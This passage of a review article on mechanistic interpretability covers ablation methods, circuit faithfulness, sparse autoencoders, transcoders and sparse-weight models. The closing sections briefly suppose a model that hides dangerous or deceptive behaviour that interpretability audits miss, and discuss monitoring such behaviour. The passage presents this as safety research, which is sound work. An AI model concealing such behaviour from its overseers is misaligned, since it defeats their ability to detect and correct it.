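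The result for factual recall was more extreme. Miller and colleagues tested the Pythia-2.8b circuit that identifies an athlete's sport as football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. Information about the wrong sport from outside the circuit evidently overrode the circuit every time. Using average activations instead gave a very different accuracy. The original researchers were not looking for a full circuit, so this doesn't refute their claim, but it shows how much of the computation such an account can leave out.

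There is often no single correct ablation method, because the replacement values are part of the definition of the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation is suitable if it only has to choose between names. The faithfulness of 1.00 for the Llama-7B box circuit was measured with mean ablation, and it might be lower if the replacement values were activations from other prompts.

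This also limits what benchmarks for automatic circuit discovery can show. A benchmark needs a known circuit, and one source is a tiny transformer that researchers compile from a program instead of training. Miller and colleagues used one whose program calculates, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when researchers swap in activations from another input, which leaves the information unchanged.

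Earlier researchers tested three discovery algorithms against a reference circuit suited to zero ablation, although the algorithms replace activations with other activations rather than zeros. All three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the algorithms' ablation method and had all three score single connections, every one recovered it perfectly. A ranking of algorithms can therefore depend on which of them use the same ablation method as the benchmark. If a compiled program with a few components has two defensible circuits, a trained model with billions of parameters may have many more.

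More than one explanation can also pass the same test, as with the alternative layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. A better search would find more such paths, but the test couldn't show which ones the model normally uses, because they all pass it.

### Tracing features instead of neurons

If single neurons are the wrong units, researchers can try to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

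c = e + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ

Here c is the vector a layer adds to the residual stream, each v is a feature, each β is the strength of that feature, and k is usually less than 500. The remaining term, e, is the part of the vector that the features don't capture. The model still uses whatever information e contains, so an explanation in terms of features has a gap at every layer where e isn't zero. Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, leave a similar remainder.

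According to Gao and colleagues, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in earlier work needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to find circuits for various behaviours in production models. Gao and colleagues note that this approach doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. A follow-up made progress on the attention patterns but usually didn't find simple circuits there, because the heads' functions seem to overlap.

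The gap in explaining attention is serious for binding because the Llama-7B circuit depends on heads attending to the right box and the right object. Feature tracing is therefore more promising for the MLP layers that the head-based accounts do not break down. Even there, there is reason for caution, because Friedman and Song's transcoder for Gemma-2-2B accounted for noticeably less of the output after they edited a fact.

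Cross-layer transcoders may handle corrections between neighbouring layers better than sparse autoencoders do. An autoencoder represents one layer's vector, including material that the next layer cancels, while a transcoder that spans both layers could represent their net effect. Patrawala and colleagues describe this as a theoretical advantage.

Gao and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to methods that learn new features and then look for circuits among them. These methods produce readable circuits by hiding complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanism.

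### Models trained with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by training models that are easier to interpret from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value.

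One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the presence signal to find the mark and copies the type signal to the final token, where the model predicts the matching mark. The researchers describe all 12 nodes and nine connections in this circuit, including what the MLP neurons do. None of the studies in the table is that detailed.

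In another task, which is close to entity binding, the code sets a variable called "current" to either a set or a string, and the model must later continue "current" in a way that suits its type. One head copies the name "current" to the token that shows the type. A later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the end. This is much like the lexical mechanism in *Mixing Mechanisms*, where the model uses a word in the question to find the entity paired with it. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly disentangled and think it may be hard to understand without task-specific data.

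The researchers confirmed that their circuits are sufficient for the tasks and that deleting them from the model severely harms performance. These checks are less strict than the completeness test that exposed the gaps in GPT-2 small. The researchers also say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a more demanding test.

The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-J's 6 billion parameters. They do not expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, but they hope to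 build interpretable ones as capable as GPT-3.

A sparse model's circuit also doesn't automatically explain a dense model. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which steeply raised the probability that the dense model would use a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and extending them to a model like Llama-7B would require a sparse counterpart that can do the same tasks.

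### Is completeness the right aim?

Researchers disagree about how much of this is worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to fully understand a model's computations. The best argument for seeking complete accounts is that average scores can hide the behaviour that matters most. The clearest example is the GPT-2 small circuit, which scored well on average but reproduced few of the model's errors. If a model behaved dangerously on one prompt in 10,000, a circuit could omit the components responsible and still have an excellent faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues recommend testing circuits in the worst case as well as on average, partly because they found large differences between prompts.

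Self-repair adds to this concern. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to withstand the removal of a more important component. A safety team that disabled components one at a time and ignored those whose removal did little harm could miss some of the most important ones.

Others think that partial accounts are enough for many purposes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope to use them to find inputs that make a model fail, and Rushing and Nanda's defence of circuit discovery also accepts that researchers needn't know each component's exact effect. There is good evidence that partial accounts can be useful:

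- For prediction, Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model recognises nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.
- For editing, ROME changes facts reliably although researchers still disagree about where the model stores them.
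- For monitoring, propositional probes recover many pairings that a model's answers misstate, without any circuit for how the model forms them.

Completeness can't be the only goal. Miller and colleagues cite Lee Sharkey's suggestion that a good circuit balances faithfulness, completeness and simplicity, since the entire network is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing. They also cite Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's argument that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every interpretation leaves something out.

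Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the project of mechanistic interpretability itself in a 2025 commentary, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is one reason for such doubts. If so, even unlimited labour and better tools would not produce an account that a person could follow.

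How much completeness matters seems to depend on the claim. Researchers can check a prediction or an edit against the model's behaviour, and a partial account that passes is useful whatever it omits. The case for completeness is much stronger when the claim is that a model has no hidden way of producing some behaviour, because any unexplained component could provide one.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would take far less computation than explaining everything a model does, and they think it could help developers argue that a system is safe. But researchers would have to choose the examples, so the resulting circuit could still miss forms of deception they did not think to include.
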